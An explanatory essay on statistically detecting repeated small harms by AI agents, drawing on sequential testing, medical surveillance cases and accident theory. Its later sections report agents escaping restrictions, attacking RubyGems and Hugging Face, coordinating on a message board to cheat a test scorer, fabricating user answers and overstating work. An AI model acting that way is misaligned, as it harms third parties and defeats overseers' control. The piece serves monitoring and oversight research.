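Under a rule like Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, someone has to determine whether minor incidents have become significantly more frequent. For the refund agent, the question is whether it wrongly refuses more requests than human staff would, or whether a month with many wrong refusals was due to chance. A single business sees too few wrong refusals to tell. Statisticians have had good methods for this since the 1940s, but the methods need many records, which are usually harder to get than the methods themselves.

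### Where the records come from

The agent's log is the most complete source, since it lists every request and decision. It doesn't show which refusals were wrong, so they must be checked against the returns policy. At a million requests a month, another AI model will usually do the checking, and its mistakes matter a lot when errors are rare. If it wrongly marks 0.2% of correct decisions as errors, a clerk who really errs on 0.2% of requests will appear to err on 0.4%. The usual precautions are to have people re-check a sample of the model's results and use the same checker for the agent and the staff.

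Searches of logs can miss security incidents, so they can also miss a $6 error. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and it described three incidents on 30 July 2026. In August it discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

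Complaints come from people who know that something went wrong and take the time to report it. Outside observers can sometimes record harms without complaints or the company's logs. For example, cameras on school buses recorded robotaxis driving past. Outsiders can't watch a refund decision, but a consumer group could test refunds by buying and returning goods. It would need thousands of purchases to measure an error rate of 0.4%.

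Public databases collect events that have already attracted attention. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, describes how an agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib after he rejected its code. The volunteer reconstructs the event in detail and estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without its operator's direction. His account is useful evidence that such an attack can happen, but it doesn't help estimate how often, because nobody knows how many rejections agents have accepted without retaliating.

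### Why a count needs a denominator

Complaints to the Better Business Bureau that mention AI or automation rose by 51% between 2023 and 2025. If businesses doubled their use of AI customer service over that period, complaints per conversation fell by about a quarter, but if their use didn't increase, the service got much worse. We can't tell which happened without knowing the number of conversations.

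The right denominator for a harm rate is the number of opportunities for that harm. For wrong refusals, this is the number of refund requests from customers who were entitled to a refund, though the refund example uses all requests for simplicity. If an agent also answers 10 million questions about opening hours, those shouldn't be counted, because they give it no opportunity to wrongly refuse a refund.

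Under-reporting distorts a comparison most when it affects the two sides differently. Suppose 60% of customers complain when a clerk wrongly refuses them, because they can argue with her, but only 30% complain when an agent does. Wrongful refusal rates of 0.2% for the clerk and 0.4% for the agent would then both appear as 0.12% in the complaints file. Staff under-report too. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's automated monitor of its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported and found further incidents. Complaints can therefore show that a problem exists, but they can't reliably rule one out.

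### What developers have published

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, provides some of the most careful figures. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using an AI grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. They had GPT-5.4 answer real conversations from an earlier model's users and used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave, before looking at its behaviour in real use.

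Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that its training rewards. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and real use, which engineers may be able to fix. For now, a developer can't rely on a forecast instead of counting cases after release.

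Their data also leave out business customers and all use through the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. A refund agent would most likely fall into one of these excluded categories.

OpenAI reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, and none at the highest level, in five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. These came from tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work), so there was fewer than one alert per 10,000 trajectories, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its model Claude Mythos Preview found that the model circumvented a restriction in less than 0.01% of completions (single outputs) and was clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%.

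Outside researchers found figures that look far worse. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In 1.8% of the public sessions, the agent severely oversold its work, for example by claiming that tests had passed when it hadn't run them. Severe overselling doesn't always do much lasting damage. In one session, a faulty tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen blank answers, so the agent made up the answers and recorded them as the user's decisions. The user noticed, and the agent's file was withdrawn.

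The gap between 1.8% and 0.01% comes partly from the different units. A long coding session might contain 200 completions. If a model misbehaved in 0.01% of completions, independently each time, about 2% of such sessions would include at least one instance. A developer could therefore easily make the same conduct look about 200 times rarer by reporting it per completion instead of per session. The two sources counted different behaviours, so this calculation doesn't show that their rates agree.

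The choice of sessions matters as much. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the 1.8% rate comes from 4,788 public sessions, while the rate in 3,627 sessions from the researchers' own organisation, Transluce, was 0.1%. The researchers also warn against comparing models on their data, because each model had a different, non-random set of sessions. Even a reliable rate doesn't establish a pattern on its own, because human programmers also sometimes claim that untested code works. A fair comparison would need their rate for the same jobs.

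### The sequential probability ratio test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test to decide whether a batch of shells met its specification while testing as few shells as possible. An inspector examines one case at a time, updates a running score, and stops as soon as the score is high or low enough to decide, so she doesn't have to choose the number of cases in advance.

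The person testing for a pattern has to choose two hypotheses. For the refund agent, the first is that it wrongly refuses 0.2% of requests, as human staff do, and the second is that it wrongly refuses 0.4%. She also chooses how much risk of each mistake to accept, for example a 1% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a doubled rate.

Each case then gets a score, which is the natural logarithm of its probability under the second hypothesis divided by its probability under the first:

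- A wrong refusal scores ln(0.004 / 0.002) = +0.693.
- Any other decision scores ln(0.996 / 0.998) = −0.002.

One wrong refusal raises the total by about as much as 346 correct decisions lower it. This is because a wrong refusal is twice as probable if the agent's rate is 0.4% as it is if the rate is 0.2%, while a correct decision is almost equally probable at either rate.

The inspector stops when the total reaches either of two lines, which depend only on the two risks. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* gives the formulas. At the upper line, ln(0.90 / 0.01) = 4.50, the record so far is 90 times as probable at a rate of 0.4% as at 0.2%, and she raises the alarm. At the lower line, ln(0.10 / 0.99) = −2.29, the record is about ten times as probable at 0.2% as at 0.4%, and she clears the agent.

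*More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) shows that for yes-or-no outcomes, the same rule can be drawn as two parallel lines on a chart of errors against cases. The refund figures give the following lines.

| Cases checked | Clear the agent at or below | Raise the alarm at or above | Expected errors at 0.2% | Expected errors at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | not yet possible | 8 | 1 | 2 |
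| 1,000 | not yet possible | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 11 | 21 | 10 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 36 | 20 | 40 |

The average number of cases needed is the average total at which the test stops, divided by the average score per case. If the agent's true rate is 0.4%, the test stops at 4.50 nine times in ten and at −2.29 otherwise, for an average of 3.82. The average score per case is 0.004 × 0.693 − 0.996 × 0.002006, or 0.000775, which gives about 4,930 cases. If the true rate is 0.2%, the same calculation gives about 3,610. The formula leaves out how far the last case takes the total past the line, so the real averages are slightly higher, and 5,000 is a fair round figure for the 0.4% rate.

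One business with 500 requests a month would need about ten months to collect that many cases. The 2,000 businesses together handle nearly 1,400 requests an hour, so if they pooled their records, the test would take about three and a half hours. If the developer replaces the model every month, a single business will never finish testing a version before it is replaced.

A test with the sample size fixed in advance would need roughly 9,000 cases for the same two risks. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error risks needs fewer cases on average under either hypothesis. The reduction is similar for more common errors. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the method to checking whether an agent still passes 90% of its test tasks or has dropped to 80%. With a 5% false-alarm risk and a 10% miss risk, it puts the fixed sample at about 109 runs, while Wald's formulas give an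 average of about 54.

Small differences take many more cases to detect. If the inspector wanted to catch an agent with a rate of 0.25% instead of 0.4%, she would need about 66,000 cases. One business would take eleven years to collect them, while all 2,000 together would take two days. She therefore has to use her judgement about harm and cost, not just mathematics, to decide how large an excess is worth catching.

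### Harold Shipman and heart surgery

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered patients, mostly older women, for more than two decades before the police arrested him in 1998. A public inquiry counted 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones. Any one death of an elderly patient at home looked ordinary, and only the total was unusual. Repeated small harms are far less serious than murder, but they are hard to detect for the same reason.

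Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied Wald's test to the record of Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his patients. They compared deaths among his patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997 with the number expected from other doctors' figures. The test was risk-adjusted, meaning that the score accounted for each patient's expected risk, so a doctor wouldn't look dangerous merely for having older patients. It could have raised an alarm in 1985. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, point out that this was 13 years before his arrest and that most of his victims were still alive then.

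But with a different data source and comparison group, the alarm in the 2003 study came only in 1997. Spiegelhalter and Best also acknowledge that the data behind the earlier date didn't exist in usable form at the time. Nobody was collecting death rates for individual family doctors. When researchers at Imperial College London later linked official records to test whether routine monitoring was feasible, they could go back only to 1993. A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a British inquiry into events at a hospital's neonatal unit, estimates that their analysis would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. That warning would still have been valuable because his excess deaths were rising. According to *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, in the magazine Plus, he had about 10 more deaths a year than expected in the early 1990s and nearly 40 more by 1998.

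The Imperial researchers also looked at other doctors. They used a CUSUM chart, a relative of Wald's test in which the total never falls below zero, so years of good results can't hide a later change. Spiegelhalter and Best report that 12 of 1,009 doctors crossed the alarm line, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their death rates. If the same share of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales had crossed the line, there would have been about 320 doctors to investigate.

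Even the figure of 12 depends on the settings. *Following Shipman*, the same project's paper in a medical journal, reports that 33 of 1,009 doctors, again including Shipman, crossed a threshold with a 97% chance of detecting a large excess and a 5% false-alarm rate.

Heart surgery is a less extreme example. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues examined operations on babies between 1984 and 1995 at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where a scandal over death rates led to a public inquiry. Their test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published. It found no significant deviation for a London team that performed heart surgery on adults. That is reassuring, because a method that flagged every team would also have flagged Bristol.

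*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a larger comparison, covering 23,020 bypass operations in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. The researchers set the test to detect a doubling of the odds of death within 30 days. The test flagged six instances of a hospital having a bad year, compared with five in the state's public reports. This is decent agreement, although the state's reports are themselves statistical judgements and don't establish which hospitals were unsafe. All of these studies were also retrospective, so the researchers already knew the outcomes and didn't have to decide at the time whether to suspend a surgeon.

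### How drug regulators manage without a denominator

Doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects to large databases, such as those run by the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization. The databases don't record the people who took a drug and were fine, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Regulators instead use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. The same method would work on complaints about AI agents.

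| Invented complaints | About wrong refusals | About anything else | Share about wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund agent | 120 | 280 | 30% |
| All other agents | 2,000 | 18,000 | 10% |

The proportional reporting ratio is 30% divided by 10%, or 3. Under a widely used rule that Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, a drug and side effect deserve a closer look if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared value, a standard test of chance, is at least 4. The refund agent would easily meet these criteria.

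The method still works when complaints are under-reported, as long as all kinds are affected about equally. If only one in ten affected customers complains, whatever the problem, the shares stay the same. The method fails when something other than the agent's refusals changes the mix of complaints. After a news story about wrongful refusals, customers may report more of them, and the ratio will rise even though the agent hasn't changed. The ratio would also rise if the developer fixed some other fault. If the 280 other complaints fell to 80, the share about refusals would double to 60% with no increase in refusals.

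Comparing the mix of complaints about different agents misses an agent that does everything badly, because its mix is the same as everybody else's. The comparison also fails if most of the other agents run on the same model and share the fault. Drug regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the drug is to blame. For AI agents, the next step would be to get the logs and test how often the harm occurs across all of the agent's actions.

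### False alarms among thousands of agents

When a regulator tests many agents, even a 1% risk of a false alarm can produce many wrong findings. Suppose it tests 5,000 agents, of which 50 have double the human error rate. The test will catch about 45 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 50 of the remaining 4,950, so more than half of the flagged agents will have been flagged by mistake.

Testing one agent continuously also produces false alarms. With pooled records, the refund test takes about 2.6 hours on average to clear a good agent. If the inspector restarts the test each time it clears the agent, she will run about 277 tests a month and can expect almost three false alarms, even though the agent is no worse than the staff.

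A stricter threshold for flagging an agent would reduce false alarms. Lowering the false-alarm risk from 1% to 0.01% only about doubles the average number of cases needed to catch a bad agent, from about 4,930 to 10,300. With pooled records, this takes under eight hours instead of three and a half, and the constant false alarms drop to about one every three years. At a single business it would take 20 months, so pooling again helps most.

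The Imperial researchers controlled the "false discovery rate", the share of all alarms that are wrong, which is usually what a regulator with a limited staff cares about. Spiegelhalter and Best add that an alarm should only start a cautious, staged investigation into its causes, since they expect many alarms to come from poor data or an unusual mix of patients. Spiegelhalter (2011), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, connects such screening with risk-based inspection, in which the figures help to decide whom to inspect. A false alarm that leads first to a request for logs wastes an afternoon, which is much less serious than a mistaken ban.

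### Copies that fail together

Wald's formulas assume that each case is independent of the others. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, so they don't fit this assumption well. One outdated returns policy could produce 40 wrong refusals over a weekend. Seven in quick succession are enough to reach the upper line, so the alarm would sound on Saturday morning. The 40 customers would have lost money, but the inspector would be wrong to conclude that the agent has a steady error rate of 0.4%. TU Berlin warns that using the formulas mechanically on dependent data can make the true error risks "orders of magnitude" larger than intended.

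Statisticians deal with this by counting causes as well as cases. If wrong refusals typically arrive in batches of five, 20 of them amount to about four separate events, and the inspector needs roughly five times as many requests, or 25,000, for equally good evidence. The 2,000 businesses together handle that many in 18 hours, while one business takes about four years. Examining the batches also helps, because a single cause behind 40 refusals may be easy to find and fix.

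Dependence also limits what anyone can conclude about the future. With a million records from one version of an agent, a regulator can know that version's error rate very precisely and still know little about the next version. Proving that a repair worked requires records from after the repair.

### Disputed baselines

In 2013, a newspaper controversy over "needless deaths" in English hospitals depended partly on what counted as a high death rate. Spiegelhalter (2013) applied two official definitions of an outlier to the same mortality indicator for 142 hospital trusts, the bodies that run English hospitals. One definition flagged 29 trusts and the other flagged 11. He also regretted that his team had once used "excess deaths" for the gap between observed and expected numbers, because people so readily took it to mean avoidable deaths. Somebody who reads that the refund agent made 2,000 "excess"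 refusals could likewise assume that those refusals were avoidable.

The figure of 0.2% for human staff would be at least as contentious. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 refund decisions by staff and finds 20 errors. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.12% to 0.31%. The agent's error rate would be only about 30% higher than the staff's at the top of that range, but more than three times as high at the bottom. Checking 100,000 decisions would narrow the range to about 0.17% to 0.23%, but few businesses have audited their staff on that scale.

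The agent and the staff may also get different work. If a shop sends simple requests to the agent and disputed ones to staff, the agent will look better than it is. Risk adjustment corrects for this by giving each request its own expected error rate. If staff wrongly refuse 0.1% of simple requests and 1% of disputed ones, a correct decision on a disputed request counts about ten times as much in the agent's favour as one on a simple request.

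Adjustment only works for recorded differences. Among the Imperial study's doctors, death rates still varied more than 30-fold after adjustment for patients' age, because the records contained little else about the patients. The researchers therefore widened the range of results they would accept as normal, which statisticians call an allowance for overdispersion. The wider range spares innocent doctors, but some bad ones also fall within it.

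A regulator can't remove these disagreements, but it can define the baseline before anyone sees the results, and also publish the results under the main alternatives. If the refund agent is significantly worse than staff under every reasonable baseline, the supplier has little left to dispute. If the answer changes with the baseline, it isn't yet known whether the agent is worse.

### Categories drawn after the fact

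Jane Bolding, an American nurse, stood trial in 1988 because patients kept having cardiac arrests on her shifts. The Royal Statistical Society's *Dealing with uncertainty in medical murder cases* (2022) describes evidence that she had been the primary nurse for 57 of them, while the number in comparable periods had never exceeded five. The judge found this insufficient because at most it placed her at the scene. In the Netherlands, a court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk, partly on statistical evidence, but she was acquitted at a retrial. The Royal Statistical Society identifies a serious error in how that evidence combined separate tests. Critics also argued that her colleagues classified some deaths as suspicious only after they began to suspect her.

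An analyst who searches an agent's log can easily mistake chance for a pattern. If she checks 100 kinds of error, each with a 1% risk of a false alarm, she can expect one alarm on average even when the agent is behaving normally. If she can also define new kinds of error as she searches, such as refusals involving shoes and then refusals involving shoes on Tuesdays, she will almost always find something that looks like a pattern.

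The standard remedy is to fix the categories before looking at the results. Williams and colleagues froze their list of misbehaviours and their grader's instructions before they looked at the real results for GPT-5.4, and they registered their main hypotheses in advance. If an analyst notices something unexpected, she can define it as a category and test it on new records that played no part in suggesting it. A hospital might have to wait years for those records, but with pooled records the refund agent's new cases will have arrived by the end of the afternoon.

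Newer methods let an auditor search for groups of cases where a system fails too often and test them in the same process. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) treats the test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and, before seeing each result, bets that the system will fail in the group of cases she has picked. The odds are set so that she can't expect to make money if the system is as good as its developer claims. In that case, her chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%, however often she checks her winnings and whichever groups she picks along the way. If she reaches $100, she can reject the developer's claim.

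### Pooling, privacy and trade secrets

Pooling helps enormously in the refund example, but the 2,000 businesses have good reasons not to share their records. Refund requests contain names, purchases and sometimes medical or intimate details. A shop also doesn't want its competitors to learn how many of its shoes customers return, and the supplier may not want anybody to know its error rate. Sometimes no single company could pool everything. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several providers' models, so no provider saw everything the agent was doing.

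One compromise is for developers to study the conversations themselves while protecting users' privacy. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information, used only conversations from users who allowed it, and published only aggregate results. They also tested whether outsiders could make forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats, instead of private data. Those forecasts were weaker but still informative. Public chats may therefore help a university group estimate how a new model will behave, but no public collection contains a particular agent's refund decisions.

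Wald's test allows more privacy because the total score is the sum of the scores for each case. A business can check its own requests, add up the scores and send a single number each day to a regulator or an independent body, without disclosing any customer's name. If the daily number is also commercially sensitive, cryptographic methods can compute a sum without revealing the individual entries to anyone, including whoever receives the total.

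Under this arrangement, the recipient can't check how each business classified its refusals, so it would need the right to audit a sample. It also can't search a single number for new kinds of error. In a sum, good results elsewhere can hide a problem at a few businesses, so the businesses might have to report separate totals for, say, each type of request. They would also need a shared identifier to know that they are all reporting on the same version of the same agent.

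## Whether small harms give warning of large ones

A business that wants to let the refund agent settle $600 warranty claims will look at how it has handled $6 refunds. The business can establish that the agent makes too many small mistakes by counting them, but it also wants to know whether large ones will follow. Safety engineers have argued about this since the 1930s, and OpenAI's agents were a test case in 2026.

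### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, gave the best-known answer in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He wrote that of 330 similar accidents to the same worker, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would also reduce deaths.

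Heinrich based his ratio on limited data from insurance claims and employers' records. He later acknowledged that few data existed on minor injuries, let alone on accidents that hurt nobody. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant who re-examined the book in 2011, couldn't find the original files. Heinrich also counted an injury as "major" if somebody had reported it to an insurer or a state compensation office. Most of those injuries were far from fatal, so his ratio provides very little evidence about disasters.

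Later evidence was worse for the triangle. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken its improving rate of personal injuries for a sign that its refineries were running safely. Drying floors and wearing gloves can prevent falls and cut fingers, but the explosion followed the overfilling of a tower with flammable liquid, which those measures don't prevent. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that fatal and non-fatal accident rates in Finnish construction moved in opposite directions, though changes in how many minor accidents firms reported could explain some of that.

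A narrower version of Heinrich's idea has survived. Bellamy (2015) sorted about 23,000 Dutch workplace accidents by hazard and concluded that minor accidents carry information about severe ones when both involve the same hazard. For example, a near-fall from a scaffold can be a warning of a later fatal fall, but it doesn't indicate the risk of a gas explosion.

A minor event is evidence that a major one may follow to the extent that they share a cause. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 agents have a habit of working around restrictions. In a given month, 60 of those 100 commit a minor violation, and 45 of the other 900 do so by accident. An agent that commits a minor violation therefore has a 57% chance of having the habit, up from 10%. But if a badly written instruction causes all the violations and affects every agent equally, the chance stays at 10%.

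The refund agent's mistakes may or may not be a sign of larger ones to come, depending on their cause. If it wrongly refuses refunds because it misreads conditions in the returns policy, it will probably misread warranties too. If it refuses them because somebody loaded last year's policy by mistake, its record on refunds is no reason to keep it from handling warranty claims.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

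Between April and July 2026, OpenAI's agents took a number of unauthorised actions, and the worst came near the end. Several of the earlier ones were serious intrusions or possible crimes, so the sequence can show whether lesser incidents gave warning of a worse one, but not whether trivial harms predict disasters.

On 11 and 12 May, agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems closed registration for new accounts for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reports that the agents also tried to steal users' credentials, but that RubyGems found no evidence they succeeded. The agents seem to have wanted publicly available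 documents from British local councils.

Outside researchers attributed the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents. Their evidence, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, includes hundreds of packages labelled "oai" and 49 files that agents had also fetched in an incident on a German programming wiki. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were responsible. The wiki incident also began in May. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), agents made more than 15,000 edits to the site, which they used as a message board, and kept posting after its administrator started deleting their pages.

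On 18 June, an agent entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that agents had tried to enter four government sites and had written files to an internal server at one of them, according to Infobae's *Agentes de OpenAI escanearon un sitio de la ONU* (2026). The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agents had reached patients' records.

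The mildest case, in which OpenAI itself bore the loss, involved a model it was using internally for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company told the model to post a research result only to Slack, its workplace chat. The model spent an hour getting past its restrictions and posted the result publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI doesn't date the post, but it paused the model over incidents like this one and had restored access several weeks before 20 July, so the post can hardly be later than June. OpenAI removed it quickly, but competitors in a public contest had already seen the method, and several record-setting entries used it.

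From 11 to 13 July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its live dataset servers, obtained some internal data and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that, as of 1 October, OpenAI still considered this the most severe case it had found.

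More reports followed in late September. The agents that scanned the United Nations site had targeted a trade statistics portal and got past a filter meant to block them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI AI agents bombarded the United Nations with aggressive tactics* quotes a UN spokeswoman who said that no confidential information was compromised and the site kept working, but called the incident "an extremely worrying fundamental breakdown in AI containment". TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* reports that the researcher who found the scans thought the link to OpenAI "highly likely", but that nobody had confirmed it. In the United States, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had collected public data from government sites in unexpected ways. The research laboratory Transluce also found a crude, failed attack on an Education Department site, presumably by OpenAI's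 agents. The department found no effect on its site or databases.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When others learned of OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN statistics site | 13 April to 19 June | An outside researcher | Late September |
| RubyGems | 11–12 May | RubyGems, at the time | 11 September |
| German wiki | From May | The wiki's administrator; OpenAI staff | Early September |
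| Public GitHub post | Probably by June | OpenAI, quickly | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 10 September | Australia told on 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Hugging Face told on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| US government sites | Before late September | OpenAI and Transluce | 25 September |

Most of these incidents happened before the Hugging Face break-in, but outsiders only learned afterwards whose agents were responsible. RubyGems knew in May that it was under attack, but it couldn't warn anybody about OpenAI's agents because it didn't know they were the attackers. Australia didn't hear about the incident involving its health portal for twelve weeks.

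In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the software developer Willison (2026) gives two possible explanations for the four months that RubyGems waited. Either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face incident, or it found the attack and kept quiet. In the first case, OpenAI could not have used the RubyGems attack as a warning.

Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, cites unnamed OpenAI employees who had known about the agents' activity on the wiki for weeks. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI saw it as another instance of misbehaviour it had already documented in its coding agents. That may be accurate, but it is a poor reason to be less concerned. If the same behaviour appears in coding agents and then on a stranger's website, a shared cause becomes more likely.

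### Whether a shared cause was visible before July

Since outsiders couldn't connect the incidents, only OpenAI could have spotted a common cause in time. Its technical report describes several early signals. On 8 May, during training, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that required it. The agent tried to reach the internet through an internal software server and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, helped by messages that agents had left for one another on that server. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

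On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test. They also found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' activity made the server unavailable, and the next day investigators found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

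In both May and July, agents faced tasks they couldn't complete by permitted means. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI's later review of its training records found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around such obstacles, and that models did this more often as training went on.

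An outside investigation supports this account of the motive. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary. They then worked for days on getting the test's automatic scorer to accept the cheating. But the investigation can't show what was visible in May. OpenAI had asked only about 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), and even the longer period covered in the published version starts on 26 June.

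The GitHub post is better evidence that somebody could have seen the cause in time. OpenAI paused that model, trained it to remember its instructions better on long tasks and built a new monitor, then restored access several weeks before 20 July. At least one team therefore understood, probably before the Hugging Face break-in, that a persistent model may look for ways out of its restrictions. The company apparently didn't apply that lesson to its cybersecurity tests.

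It is easy to judge the people who responded to the alert of 27 June too harshly in hindsight. In an experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told how it ended thought that outcome had been more likely all along than people who were told nothing. Readers today know what happened two weeks after the alert, but the responders didn't. They may also have been used to alerts that led nowhere. OpenAI's separate monitor for its coding agents, for example, was raising six or seven moderate alerts a day.

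OpenAI also has the benefit of hindsight when it says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Its engineers improved that monitoring after they knew what the agents had done. The next incident may look different, so it will be a fairer test of the monitoring.

One way to guard against hindsight is to ask what a careful person would have decided on each date with the information she had. The single failed attempt on 8 May justified a note in a file. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them, and a pause to find out why would have been reasonable. By 5 July they also had a server under unauthorised control. That was reason enough to keep the tests off until they understood how the agents had done it and had closed the message board, even without foreseeing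 an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response were not yet aware of the message board or its significance, although responders had found it about a week earlier.

The shared cause was partly visible by late June. By 5 July there was enough evidence to justify a longer pause, although the victim and the scale were not predictable. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) goes further and concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

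### Severity and luck

People often grade an incident by the damage it did, which can hide a warning. When OpenAI tested its new safeguards on the long-task model, it judged all the misbehaviour they missed to be low severity. In one case, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out and did no damage, but the decision to issue it was as bad as if it had worked. A near miss like this is the most useful kind of minor event because it has the same cause as the accident it could have become.

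The order in which OpenAI is reviewing its records has a similar drawback. By 1 October it had notified more than 100 organisations and was searching about 50 petabytes of data. It is reviewing the most serious incidents before lesser behaviour, such as flooding websites with requests. This is right for the victims, who need to know quickly, but anyone looking for early warnings would want the minor cases too, and the full review may take months.

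Lists of known incidents can't show how often a minor event leads to a major one. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each of these incidents.

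In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That is 8% of runs, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%. If the 19 actions had occurred independently, they would have been spread over about 18 runs. They fell in only 10, so an agent that had taken one unsanctioned action was much more likely than average to take another in the same run. This may be because some runs contained more obstacles, but whatever the cause, a first violation is a good reason to watch the rest of that run closely.

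A warning can also be a reason to stop. According to OpenAI's account of outside evaluations, the institute's security monitoring detected unauthorised activity by OpenAI's models on 28 July, and the institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. By then the institute knew about the Hugging Face incident, an advantage OpenAI's responders did not have in June.

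Some people regard the Hugging Face break-in as minor compared with what could follow, because more capable agents with the same habits could do much more damage. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one. The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. In preliminary experiments, it found that the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold with the software and instructions that its customers use. That weakens the warning for agents in ordinary use, but customers run far more tasks than testers do, so even much rarer behavior can still occur.

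### Harms that build up to a catastrophe

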